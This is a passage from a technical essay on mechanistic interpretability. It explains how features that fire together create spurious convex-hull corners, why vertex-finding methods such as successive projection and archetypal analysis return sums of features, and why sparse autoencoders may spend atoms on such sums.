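The network of Elhage and colleagues rebuilds each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. In the pentagon, $v_1 + v_2$ has a projection of 1.309 onto each of its two members and negative projections onto the other three features. Even without a bias, the output contains only the correct pair, though at too high a strength. For $v_1 + v_3$, the projections are 0.191 onto each member and 0.618 onto $v_2$, so the largest output is for a feature that is absent. Training therefore favors placing features that fire together next to each other, and the sums of neighboring features become corners.

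Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested several arrangements of correlated and anticorrelated features. In their correlated pairs, both features are active or both are zero, and their strengths vary independently. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the features in each pair became perpendicular. Three pairs could not all fit this way in two dimensions, so the network formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. Anticorrelated features, which never fire together, pointed in opposite directions. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten correlated features, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular.

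The arrangement also depended on how often the features fired. In the experiment with three pairs, the hexagon appeared when features were active on less than about 5% of inputs. Between 5% and 15%, one pair collapsed into a single shared direction, and above about 25% all three pairs did.

The angle $\theta$ between two unit-length features determines how long their sum is:

$$\|v_1 + v_2\| = \sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta}.$$

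| Angle | Where it occurs | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | Anticorrelated pair | 0 |
| 120° | Three features in a plane | 1 |
| 90° | Correlated pair with enough room | 1.41 |
| 72° | Neighbours in the pentagon | 1.62 |
| 60° | Correlated pair in the hexagon | 1.73 |
| 0° | Collapsed pair | 2 |

The more closely two features align, the longer their sum. This guarantees some spurious corners in any number of dimensions, because the longest activation in a dataset is always a corner: an average of different vectors is shorter than the longest of them. Suppose at most two features fire at once, no strength exceeds 1, and every pair that fires together sometimes does so at full strength. Then the full-strength sum of the most closely aligned of these pairs is a corner if the angle between the two features is below 120°. Adding more features that fire alone doesn't change this.

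### Correlations from real text

The correlations in those experiments were artificial. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took theirs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In their setting, Bag-of-Words Superposition, each of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, is a source feature. A sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only whether each word appears. They trained autoencoders of the same type as Elhage and colleagues' network on 1,621,198 samples. The source features are therefore known, and their correlations come from real text.

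If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the direction that the network learns for it, the reconstruction of word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum over other words is the interference. If words that appear together have positive inner products, the interference brings the reconstruction closer to the right value, though earlier work mostly treated it as noise for the ReLU to remove. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it at about 0.2 instead of 1. Other words, such as "December", improved this value in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". The figure for "Beatles" was also 81%. The bias and the ReLU still prevented false positives when the related words appeared without the target.

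The directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. A linear decoder, with no ReLU, recovered which months were present with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

Two conditions favoured such arrangements: a narrow layer and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights. If a network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of about unit length, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. A network that uses correlations between features can instead project the data onto a few shared dimensions, which reduces the sum to the number of dimensions. Related words formed distinct clusters with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when weight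 decay was added. In an 800-dimensional model, however, a linear decoder was sufficient for only the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

Prieto and colleagues showed the switch between the two strategies in a smaller experiment, where they trained autoencoders on twelve synthetic features correlated like the months of the year. The features formed a circle with fewer than six dimensions and antipodal pairs with six to ten. With twelve dimensions, there was no superposition.

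The pentagon calculation also applies to a circle of twelve unit-length directions in a plane, although Prieto and colleagues do not study hulls. Neighbours are 30° apart and their sums have length 1.93. If every neighbouring pair fires together at full strength, the polygon of sums has edges 1.87 from the centre, so the features are deeper inside than in the pentagon. This doesn't prove that the months are hidden in the networks trained on text, because the circle there is a two-dimensional view of up to 1,000 dimensions, and the months may be corners once the other dimensions are included.

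In both sets of experiments, correlated features move closer together when there are too few dimensions. The results differ when there are more dimensions, partly because Elhage and colleagues' pairs have no broader pattern for a network to use, while Prieto and colleagues' words have many overlapping correlations that a few dimensions can summarise.

Evidence from a large vision model is weaker. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2 and compared how often pairs of latents fired together with how closely their atoms aligned. The correlation was statistically significant but weak, and they note that linear reconstruction methods may produce a positive correlation by themselves. The comparison also doesn't test source features directly, because some of the atoms may already be sums of source features.

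### When many features fire at once

So far, two or three features have been enough to hide the others, but a layer of a large network probably has dozens or more active at a time. If at most $k$ features are active, each activation lies in a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, spanned by its active features. With eight features in three dimensions, the activations fill eight spokes when $k = 1$ and 28 flat wedges when $k = 2$. When $k = 3$, they can fill the whole space. In a realistic layer, $k$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions, so the activations occupy thin slices with mostly empty space between them. Some interpretability researchers call this arrangement "spiky".

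The midpoint of two activations usually falls in the empty space. If the activations have no active features in common, their midpoint can need $2k$ features, more than the limit allows. This could explain why Fel and colleagues found that straight lines between tokens quickly leave the region where tokens occur. But the convex hull includes every such midpoint, so a search for its corners ignores the gaps, even though they are evidence of which features combine.

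A result from Bern and Eppstein on support vector machines, a type of classifier, indicates what the search finds instead. They study the region formed by all weighted averages of a set of points in which no point has a weight above $1/k$. Each corner of this region is the average of $k$ points that a hyperplane separates from the rest, and every such group gives a corner. Multiplying by $k$ turns the averages into sums of $k$ points.

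To apply this to features, we assume that any $k$ of them can fire together at full strength and that, for every direction, at least $k$ features have a positive projection onto it. The second condition is usually easy to meet when features greatly outnumber dimensions. When both conditions hold, every corner is a sum of exactly $k$ features, and for $k \ge 2$ no single feature is a corner. The pentagon with $k = 2$ meets both conditions.

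For large $k$, the corners also stop resembling the features that produce them. If $k$ unit-length features are perpendicular, their sum has length $\sqrt k$ and a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt k$ with each of them. The angle between the sum and each feature is 45° for two features, 69° for eight (the number of latents that Fel and colleagues allow per token), and 84° for 100, where the cosine is 0.1. Their dictionary has 32,000 atoms and their activations have 768 dimensions. Among that many random directions in that space, about 90 would have a cosine above 0.1 with any given corner by chance. Even someone with a complete list of the features would therefore struggle to tell which ones had produced the corner.

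The individual features may still be easy to read by other means. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study $m$ features in $n$ dimensions, where each feature is either on or off and its direction is known. They prove that a projection followed by a bias and a ReLU identifies the active features with high probability, even when their expected number is on the order of $n/\log m$. This requires the features to be active at random and their directions to be nearly perpendicular and evenly spread. If the method must work for every possible set of active features, the limit on their number falls to the order of $\sqrt n$ for the most regular arrangements of directions. Both limits grow with the width of the layer, whereas a search for corners can miss every feature when only two are active at once.

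Such a search may work better on real data than these assumptions suggest. Features do not fire in every combination, and the limit on active features is probably soft. Fel and colleagues found some dense features, which encode a patch's position, alongside the sparse ones. Unequal strengths can also help. If $v_1$ in the pentagon reaches 1.5 when it fires alone but never exceeds 1 when it fires with a neighbour, it is still a corner, because the edge of the larger pentagon is only 1.309 from the origin in that direction.

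## What do vertex-finding methods return when features co-occur?

Remote sensing researchers used vertex-finding methods long before anyone applied them to neural networks. One pixel of a satellite image often covers several materials, such as water, soil and grass, and its spectrum is the average of their spectra, weighted by the share of the ground each material covers. The researchers want to recover the pure spectra from the mixed ones. Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explain that this is much easier if every material has a pure pixel, which contains only that material. The analyst then only needs to find the vertices of the convex hull of the pixels' spectra.

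Topic models have the same structure. They treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word frequencies. An anchor word appears in only one topic, as "goalkeeper" might for football. If every topic has an anchor word and we plot each word by how its uses are spread across the documents, the anchor words are the corners.

Pure pixels and anchor words are both cases of separability. For a network, let $a$ be the list of an input's $m$ coefficients, and let $e_i$ be the list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The data are separable if

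$$\text{for every feature } i, \text{ some input has } a = \alpha e_i \text{ with } \alpha > 0.$$

The condition is that every feature sometimes fires alone. Fur and ears meet it, since fur fires alone on the fur coat and ears fire alone on the marble bust, but a standard vertex finder still gets them wrong.

### Successive projection

The successive projection algorithm (SPA) is simple and fast, and Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, call it a workhorse for this problem. It works as follows:

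1. Select the longest data point, $u$.
2. Remove from every data point its component along $u$, so that $x$ becomes $x - \frac{u \cdot x}{\|u\|^2}\,u$.
3. Repeat with the shortened points until the desired number of points have been selected or nothing is left.

The output is the list of selected points at their original lengths.

Take three activations, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_1 + v_2$, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ perpendicular. Their lengths are 1, 1 and 1.414, so SPA selects the sum first. Removing the component along the sum leaves

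$$v_1 \to \tfrac12(v_1 - v_2), \qquad v_2 \to \tfrac12(v_2 - v_1), \qquad v_1 + v_2 \to 0.$$

$v_1$ and $v_2$ are now tied at length 0.707. SPA selects one of them, say $v_1$, after which nothing is left. It returns one sum and one feature, and misses $v_2$ even though it was in the data.

When three perpendicular features fire alone and in every pair, SPA returns none of them. It selects $v_1 + v_2$ at length 1.41, then $v_1 + v_3$ at a remaining length of 1.22, and finally $v_2 + v_3$ at 1.15. At each step, every individual feature is shorter than the sum SPA selects.

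Gillis and Vavasis prove that SPA finds the right points, but they assume that the coefficients of every data point add up to at most one. Under this assumption, each data point is a weighted average of the sources and zero:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + \Big(1 - \sum_i a_i\Big) \cdot 0.$$

A weighted average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, so if every data point is an average of the sources, the longest data point must be a source. This argument fails for $v_1 + v_2$, because its coefficients add up to 2. Writing it as an average of $v_1$, $v_2$ and zero would give zero a weight of −1, and an average cannot have negative weights. The longest data point therefore need not be a source when features co-occur.

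In satellite images, the assumption holds because the coefficients are the fractions of a pixel that each material covers, so they cannot add up to more than one. A pixel can be half water and half soil, but not entirely both. Shadows only lower the total, which the theorem allows. A network's features have no such limit, so an image can fully activate both a fur feature and an ear feature.

As an earlier section showed, a suitable normalisation restores the assumption by moving the sum to the midpoint between $v_1$ and $v_2$. SPA then returns the two features. But the analyst has to find a normalisation that works for directions with negative entries. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) adds that normalising can amplify noise.

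Unequal strengths do not reliably help. If $v_1$ reaches strength 3 when it fires alone, SPA selects $3v_1$ first. Removing that direction makes $v_2$ and $v_1 + v_2$ identical. The tie-breaking rule of Gillis and Vavasis then selects the point that was originally longer, which is the sum. In noisy data, the choice depends on chance.

SPA also cannot return more points than the data have dimensions, since each step removes a dimension. It finds only two of the three colour arrows in the plane. Barbarino and Gillis describe a version that finds one more vertex because its first step moves the selected point to zero instead of projecting it out. They also describe successive nonnegative projection, which can find all the vertices in any number of dimensions. When every neighbouring pair in the previous section's pentagon fires at full strength, those vertices are the five sums of neighbouring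 features.

### Noise and outliers

Noise is a separate source of error. If it moves each point by at most $\varepsilon$, SPA's error is guaranteed to be at most of order $\varepsilon K^2$, where $K$ is the length of the longest source divided by the smallest singular value of the matrix of sources. When some sources nearly coincide, that singular value is small and $K$ is large. For example, two unit directions with a cosine of 0.9 make $K^2$ at least 10. Barbarino and Gillis prove that the bound cannot be improved in general when there are three or more sources.

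SPA also favours points that noise has pushed outwards, because it always selects the longest one. Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection*, scattered 1,000 noisy points over a triangle, and SPA returned a triangle that was much too large. If the data contained a single extreme outlier, SPA would select it first. High dimensions make this worse, because noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. In a layer of width 768, noise of only 0.05 per coordinate moves a typical point by about 1.4, which is the length of $v_1 + v_2$.

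Jin and colleagues propose pseudo-point SPA, which cleans the data in two steps before running SPA. The first step fits the best flat surface of $K - 1$ dimensions to the data, where $K$ is now the number of vertices, and projects every point onto it. This removes most of the noise when there are few sources and many dimensions, but does nothing for a layer in superposition, which has more features than dimensions. The second step counts the points within a radius $\Delta$ of each point, including the point itself. If there are fewer than $N$, the algorithm deletes the point. Otherwise it replaces the point with the average of the points counted. Jin and colleagues use $N = 3$ in practice and set $\Delta$ to a fifth of the greatest distance from the mean. In their simulations with three vertices, both steps reduced the error.

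Averaging nearby points removes corners created by noise, but not those created by features that often fire together. Suppose fur and ears both fire at full strength in 400 of 10,000 images. The neighbourhood of $v_1 + v_2$ then contains hundreds of points whose average is still $v_1 + v_2$, so averaging makes the spurious corner sharper. If only two images show ears without fur, the rule that deletes points with few neighbours removes both, along with the evidence that ears are a separate feature.

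Varying feature strengths make the corner less sharp but don't remove it. If the activations fill the unit square evenly, $\Delta$ is about 0.14, and averaging moves the corner from (1, 1) to about (0.94, 0.94). The corner then has length 1.33, compared with about 0.94 for the end of each feature's own axis, so SPA still selects the sum first.

Some versions of SPA guard against outliers by checking that each selected point helps reconstruct the rest of the data. The sum of features that often fire together passes this check because it reconstructs many activations.

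### When features never fire alone

In these examples SPA fails although every feature fires alone. The opposite can also happen. Sometimes the data determine the features even though none of them ever appears by itself. The usual condition for this is that the coefficients are sufficiently scattered. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, state it in two parts. First, the cone of the coefficient lists that occur in the data must contain a certain round cone:

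$$\Big\{a \ge 0 : \sum_i a_i \ge \sqrt{m-1}\,\|a\|\Big\} \subseteq \operatorname{cone}\big(a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(N)}\big),$$

where $a^{(j)}$ lists the coefficients of input $j$. Second, no set of $m$ perpendicular directions other than the coordinate axes may have a cone that contains all the coefficient lists.

With three features, we can draw both conditions on the slice where the coefficients add up to one, which is a triangle with a feature at each corner. The round cone intersects the triangle in the circle that touches all three sides. Separability requires data at every corner, while sufficient scattering only requires the convex hull of the data to enclose this circle.

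The second part rules out the example from Laurberg and colleagues, in which three features fire in pairs at a ratio of two to one. Its six kinds of activation form a regular hexagon that exactly encloses the circle. But the hexagon fits inside both the original triangle and an upside-down one, whose corners are the false directions $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$.

Sparse features can easily meet the condition. Suppose exactly $k$ of $m$ features fire on every input, always at equal strength, and every group of $k$ features occurs. One feature then makes up at most $1/k$ of an input's total, while the round cone includes shares up to $2/m$. It follows from the definition that both parts of the condition hold when $m > 2k$. If features fire only in pairs, for example, three features fail the condition but five meet it.

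Every feature must sometimes be absent while the others are present, however. The round cone touches the wall where a parent feature is zero at a point where all the other features, including the child, are equally active. If the child never fires without the parent, no combination of inputs reaches that point. Gillis and Rajkó also give a direct argument that such a pair is ambiguous. For small enough $\epsilon$, an input with parent strength $a_p$ and child strength $a_c$ satisfies

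$$a_p v_p + a_c v_c = (a_p - \epsilon a_c)\,v_p + a_c\,(v_c + \epsilon v_p),$$

so part of the parent's direction can move into the child's without changing any activation or making a coefficient negative.

Sufficient scattering requires a different kind of method, since the features may not be among the data points. Fu and colleagues prove that, if the data are sufficiently scattered and the feature directions are linearly independent, the directions can be recovered by minimising $\det(V^\top V)$ over exact nonnegative factorisations, where the columns of $V$ are the candidate directions. Each feature's coefficients must sum to one over the dataset, which only fixes the scale. Superposition violates the independence assumption. Checking sufficient scattering is also NP-hard in general, so an analyst cannot readily confirm that it holds.

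*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) proves a related result for autoencoders. The optimal nonnegative affine autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if they are "tightly scattered", meaning their convex hull encloses a particular ellipse and touches it only along the source axes. Otherwise, the optimal code mixes the sources.

### Archetypal analysis

Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced archetypal analysis in 1994 as a way to summarise data with a few extreme examples. It approximates every data point as an average of archetypes, and every archetype is itself an average of data points. With the data as the columns of $X$, the method solves

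$$\min_{B, H} \|X - XBH\|_F^2,$$

where the entries of $B$ and $H$ are nonnegative and each of their columns adds up to one. The columns of $XB$ are the archetypes.

On the fur-and-ears square, four archetypes reproduce the data exactly when they sit on the four corners, including the spurious corner $v_1 + v_2$. Limiting the method to three archetypes does not force it to drop this sum and keep the features. If each corner occurs once, archetypes on any three corners leave a total squared error of 0.5, because the fourth corner lies 0.71 from the nearest point of the triangle. Archetypes at 0, $v_1$ and $\tfrac12 v_1 + v_2$ leave only 0.4, although the last of these is neither a feature nor a corner.

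The archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders by keeping the atoms in the convex hull of the activations. Searching hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster averages. The hull of these averages is smaller than the hull of the data, and rare activations may be averaged with more common ones. The relaxed version adds a short correction to each atom, of length at most $\delta$.

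The hull constraint excludes any direction outside the data cone. In the earlier example, the child $v_2$ fires only with its parent $v_1$ and at equal strength, so the closest available direction to $v_2$ is $v_1 + v_2$, 45° away. A correction could reach $v_2$ by cancelling the atom's $v_1$ component, but it would have to be as long as that component, so a small $\delta$ is enough only if the atom is very short.

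Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, likewise argue that an atom in the hull cannot be a pure child direction and includes components of the other children. They present this as a heuristic that relies on an extra assumption. It needs one because their synthetic children fire independently, so each child sometimes appears without the others, which puts its direction in the hull.

Subtracting the mean can remove the restriction. Suppose 0, $v_1$ and $v_1 + v_2$ are equally common, so the mean is $\tfrac23 v_1 + \tfrac13 v_2$. The point $\tfrac23(v_1 + v_2)$ lies in the hull, and subtracting the mean from it leaves $\tfrac13 v_2$, which is in the child's own direction. After centring, zero is inside the hull, so an atom can point in any direction the data span, and the constraint limits only its length. Training may still not find the child's direction.

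Fel and colleagues tested whether their method separates objects that appear together. They made twelve sets of collages, with each collage showing four objects from a set of 9 to 20. They gave every dictionary as many atoms as there were kinds of object, then found the latent that best predicted each object's presence. On activations from DINOv2, the archetypal SAE averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents.

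This is encouraging, since no object ever appeared alone. But the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 20 kinds of object are equally common, a latent that never fires is right 80% of the time, while with nine kinds it is right 56% of the time. The test also measures when a latent fires, not the direction of its atom. A latent could detect rubies perfectly even if its atom were the ruby direction plus the average direction of everything that appears with rubies.

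### The dispute over stability

The main advantage claimed for archetypal SAEs was stability. Two ordinary SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different dictionaries, so it is hard to know which atoms to trust. To measure stability, Fel and colleagues matched the atoms from separate runs and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.93 and a TopK SAE scored 0.54, with almost the same reconstruction quality.

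In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute this result to the starting point. The archetypal runs all began with the same cluster averages as their atoms, so the distance between any two dictionaries was zero before training. The ordinary SAEs began with different random atoms. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the hull constraint, they removed the constraint from an archetypal SAE and started an ordinary TopK SAE from the cluster averages. Both changes produce the same model, so they share a row in the table. Distance is the average cosine distance between matched atoms, where lower means more similar, and $R^2$ measures reconstruction.

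| Training setup | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m | $R^2$, Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| No hull constraint, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone gave the most similar dictionaries, and adding the hull constraint made them less similar and worsened the reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung then gave the archetypal SAE a random start on Pythia-160m, a small language model. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest match in the other run had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary TopK SAE. The archetypal dictionaries converged more slowly even though the runs used the same cluster averages.

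The second criticism concerns the metric. If all activations are far from zero in roughly the same direction, any two atoms near the data have a high cosine similarity, whatever they represent. Before centring, the cluster averages had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.36 in Pythia-160m and 0.30 in DINOv2. Centring brought both close to zero. The archetypal SAE paper states that the activations were standardised, which would include centring, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. It is therefore also unclear whether the hull constraint excluded any directions in the original experiments.

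The ablation is convincing about the cause of the stability in these settings, but it covers only one class of images, rabbits, and one layer of one language model, without a search over training settings. Neither side's stability figures show that the atoms are single features. SPA is perfectly stable, since it always gives the same answer on the same data when there are no ties, but in the three-feature example that answer consists entirely of sums of features.

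### What has been tried on language models

There is very little direct evidence from language models. No published study appears to have run successive projection on a language model's raw activations and checked whether each vertex was a single feature. The closest work uses related methods.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) describes a method that builds a dictionary from actual activations. ITDA goes through the data, reconstructs each activation from a few dictionary entries, and adds the activation if the error is too large. Building the dictionary takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, and the paper applies the method to Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reconstructions were about as good as an SAE's or slightly worse on Pythia models, and substantially worse on Gemma 2.

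The dictionary's entries depend on the order of the data. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ come first, the algorithm can rebuild their sum exactly from those two entries, so it doesn't add the sum. If the sum comes first, the algorithm adds the sum and then $v_1$, and it can rebuild $v_2$ by subtracting $v_1$ from the sum. The result is the same as SPA's. Leask and colleagues start the dictionary with the most frequent activations, which favours common sums. If a typical token activates dozens of features, nearly every entry is a sum whatever the order. Each entry does come with the prompt and token that produced it, so an analyst can at least see the whole context.

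*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) factorised activations from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into 100 to 400 features with nonnegative coefficients. These features steered the models' output better than SAE features did. But the method minimises reconstruction error rather than looking for corners, and the paper's tests did not check whether a feature was a sum of several features.

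*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) came closest to searching for vertices. It took an SAE trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and grouped its 16,384 latents by the directions of their atoms. It then fitted AANet, a neural version of archetypal analysis (*Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks*, 2019), to each group's contribution to the activation. AANet first transforms the data nonlinearly, so the vertices it finds may not be corners of the original activations.

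Thirteen groups seemed to have three or four vertices. Levinson tested whether a token's position among the vertices predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the group. Five of the thirteen groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. In the group with the best steering results, the vertices seemed to represent first, second and third person, although an evaluating model could not reliably recognise the second-person vertex. The group's steering score was 0.42, not far above the best random group's 0.36.

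Grammatical person suits a vertex-finding method because a passage is mostly in one person at a time and the weights can plausibly add up to one. Levinson also searched one group of latents at a time, which excludes sums of features from different groups. But the groups consist of SAE atoms, so any atom that is already a sum of features carries over into the vertices.

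## Why would a sparse dictionary spend an atom on a sum?

A sparse autoencoder can learn the same sums as successive projection, even though it doesn't search for corners. When two features fire together, a latent for their sum lets the autoencoder represent both with one latent instead of two.

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, considers a layer with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often fire together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. An analyst would like one latent per feature, but Till argues that the SAE may instead learn feature 1, feature 2 and their combination. This makes the code sparser when features 1 and 2 fire together but worsens the reconstruction when feature 3 fires. If feature 3 is rare enough and the sparsity penalty is strong enough, this solution has a lower loss than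 one latent per feature. The analyst then never learns that feature 3 exists, and the combined latent may have a plausible interpretation, such as “furry animal”.

Till doubts that tuning solves the problem. A lighter penalty reduces the benefit of learning the sum, but it also allows a less sparse code. A wider dictionary has room for feature 3, but also for more combinations. Till uses this to explain feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose in their 512-latent dictionary, and separate latents for "the" in different branches of mathematics in one with 16,384 latents. They suggested that the wider dictionary was getting closer to the network's fine-grained features. On Till's account, the network may have one feature for "the", one for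 mathematical prose and one for each branch, and the wider dictionary has room for rarer combinations of them. Later work, such as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), repeats the argument as a known limitation of SAEs.

### What a pair costs

Till gives no numbers, but we can calculate them from the loss in the first section. If two perpendicular features of unit length, $v_1$ and $v_2$, fire together at strength 1, then with separate atoms both latents are 1 and the L1 norm of the code is 2. With a joint atom $u = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt2$, only one latent is active. It equals the length of the sum, so the L1 norm falls to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$. L0, the number of active latents, falls from 2 to 1.

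For two features at an angle $\theta$, the L1 penalty for their sum is $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta}$, the length of the sum, with a joint atom and 2 without one. The reduction is 0.59 at 90° but only 0.27 at 60°, and it disappears when the features point the same way. In superposition, networks tend to place features that fire together close to each other. This makes their sum longer and more likely to be a corner, but it also shrinks the L1 reduction from giving the sum an atom. The joint atom reduces L0 by one latent at any angle.

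When features point well away from each other, their sum may not need a new atom. In the pentagon, $v_1 + v_3$ equals $0.618\,v_2$. Even with the five true directions as its dictionary, exact sparse coding would wrongly represent this sum with the atom for $v_2$, because the L1 penalty is then 0.618, compared with 2 for the two correct atoms.

A joint atom reduces the sparsity penalty more for larger groups of features. If $k$ perpendicular features fire together at strength 1, the penalty is $k$ with separate atoms and $\sqrt k$ with a joint atom, so for ten features it falls from 10 to 3.16. But an atom for ten features is useful only if that particular combination recurs.

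### One spare atom, two possible uses

Suppose a dictionary has atoms for $v_1$ and $v_2$ and has one atom left. That atom can represent either $v_1 + v_2$, which occurs on a fraction $p$ of inputs, or a third feature $v_3$, which fires at strength 1 on a fraction $q$. Assume all three directions are perpendicular, so the loss from $v_3$ adds to the loss from the other two.

Because of L1 shrinkage, an activation of length $g$ along an atom gets a latent of $g - \lambda/2$. Substituting this into the loss $(g - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives

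$$\lambda g - \tfrac14\lambda^2.$$

*Addressing feature suppression in SAEs* points out that a sufficiently weak feature, here one with strength below $\lambda/2$, would never activate its latent.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a joint firing of $v_1$ and $v_2$ costs

$$2\left(\lambda - \tfrac14\lambda^2\right) = 0.195 \ \text{ with separate atoms}, \qquad \sqrt2\,\lambda - \tfrac14\lambda^2 = 0.139 \ \text{ with the joint atom}.$$

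The joint atom saves 0.056 each time. If the pair fires on 5% of inputs, the average saving is $0.05 \times 0.056 = 0.0028$.

Without an atom, each firing of $v_3$ costs 1, because the reconstruction misses a vector of length 1. With an atom it costs $\lambda - \lambda^2/4 = 0.0975$. The saving is

$$1 - \lambda + \tfrac14\lambda^2 = \left(1 - \tfrac12\lambda\right)^2 = 0.9025.$$

The joint atom is the better use if $0.9025\,q < 0.0028$, that is, if $q$ is below about 0.3%. A missing feature adds far more to the loss per firing than an inefficient code does, so the pair has to fire about 16 times as often as the feature that the joint atom displaces.

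The ratio depends heavily on the penalty:

| $\lambda$ | Saved per joint firing | Saved per firing of $v_3$ | Break-even ratio $p/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.990 | 170 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.903 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.563 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.74 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the sum can displace a feature that is more common than the pair. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the same 5% pair displaces only features that fire on less than about 0.03% of inputs, but a feature that rare could still fire two million times in a dataset of 8 billion activations. Once every feature has an atom, giving any remaining atom to a sum lowers the loss, however small $\lambda$ is.

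*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as this kind of allocation problem. If each latent serves one feature and all features fire at strength 1, the best dictionary of $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent features. The model excludes sums by assumption, but by the calculation above, a pair at $\lambda = 0.1$ would rank with single features one sixteenth as frequent. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, as in one of the paper's simulations, a pair gets an atom only when the dictionary is about six times as wide as a single feature of the same frequency would require. This fits Till's claim that wider dictionaries contain more combinations.

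### When the proportions vary

Till assumes that the two features fire in roughly fixed proportions and worries that varying proportions would use up even more atoms. Under an L1 penalty, one joint atom is useful at any proportion. If the strengths are $a$ and $b$ with $a > b$, then

$$a v_1 + b v_2 = b\,(v_1 + v_2) + (a - b)\,v_1,$$

so the joint atom can carry the common part and the atom for $v_1$ the rest. The L1 norm falls by 0.59 times the weaker strength.

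Suppose both strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Separate atoms then have an average L1 norm of 1. Adding the joint atom reduces this to 0.805, and adding an atom for every possible proportion reduces it to 0.765, the average length of the activation. The first joint atom achieves 83% of the possible reduction. If the third feature's strength varies in the same way, and we ignore shrinkage, the break-even frequency at $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.34%, almost the same as before. All further combinations of the pair together reduce the loss by no more than an atom for a single feature that fires on 0.07% of inputs. Till's worry about endless variants of one pair therefore looks overstated for an L1 penalty, since sums of many different pairs use up more atoms.

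With an L0 penalty, if each active latent adds 0.1 to the penalty and the proportions are fixed, the joint atom saves 0.1 per joint firing, and the break-even frequency rises to 0.56%. If the strengths differ, an exact reconstruction needs two latents even with the joint atom, so the joint atom saves nothing. It reduces the penalty only when it is accurate enough to use alone, which in this example requires the strengths to differ by less than about 0.45. A hard limit on L0 that is too low, as in *Sparse but Wrong*, also mixes correlated features, but it does so because mixing improves the reconstruction.

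### What the encoder can do

These calculations use the best possible code for each activation. An SAE computes its code in one pass, and Till notes that the joint latent saves nothing if the latents for $v_1$ and $v_2$ fire alongside it. The encoder needs negative weights to turn them off. A commenter on Till's post supplied encoder directions that work. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the coordinates along $v_1$ and $v_2$, we can write the three latents as

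$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Exactly one of them is active on each of the activations $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_1 + v_2$.

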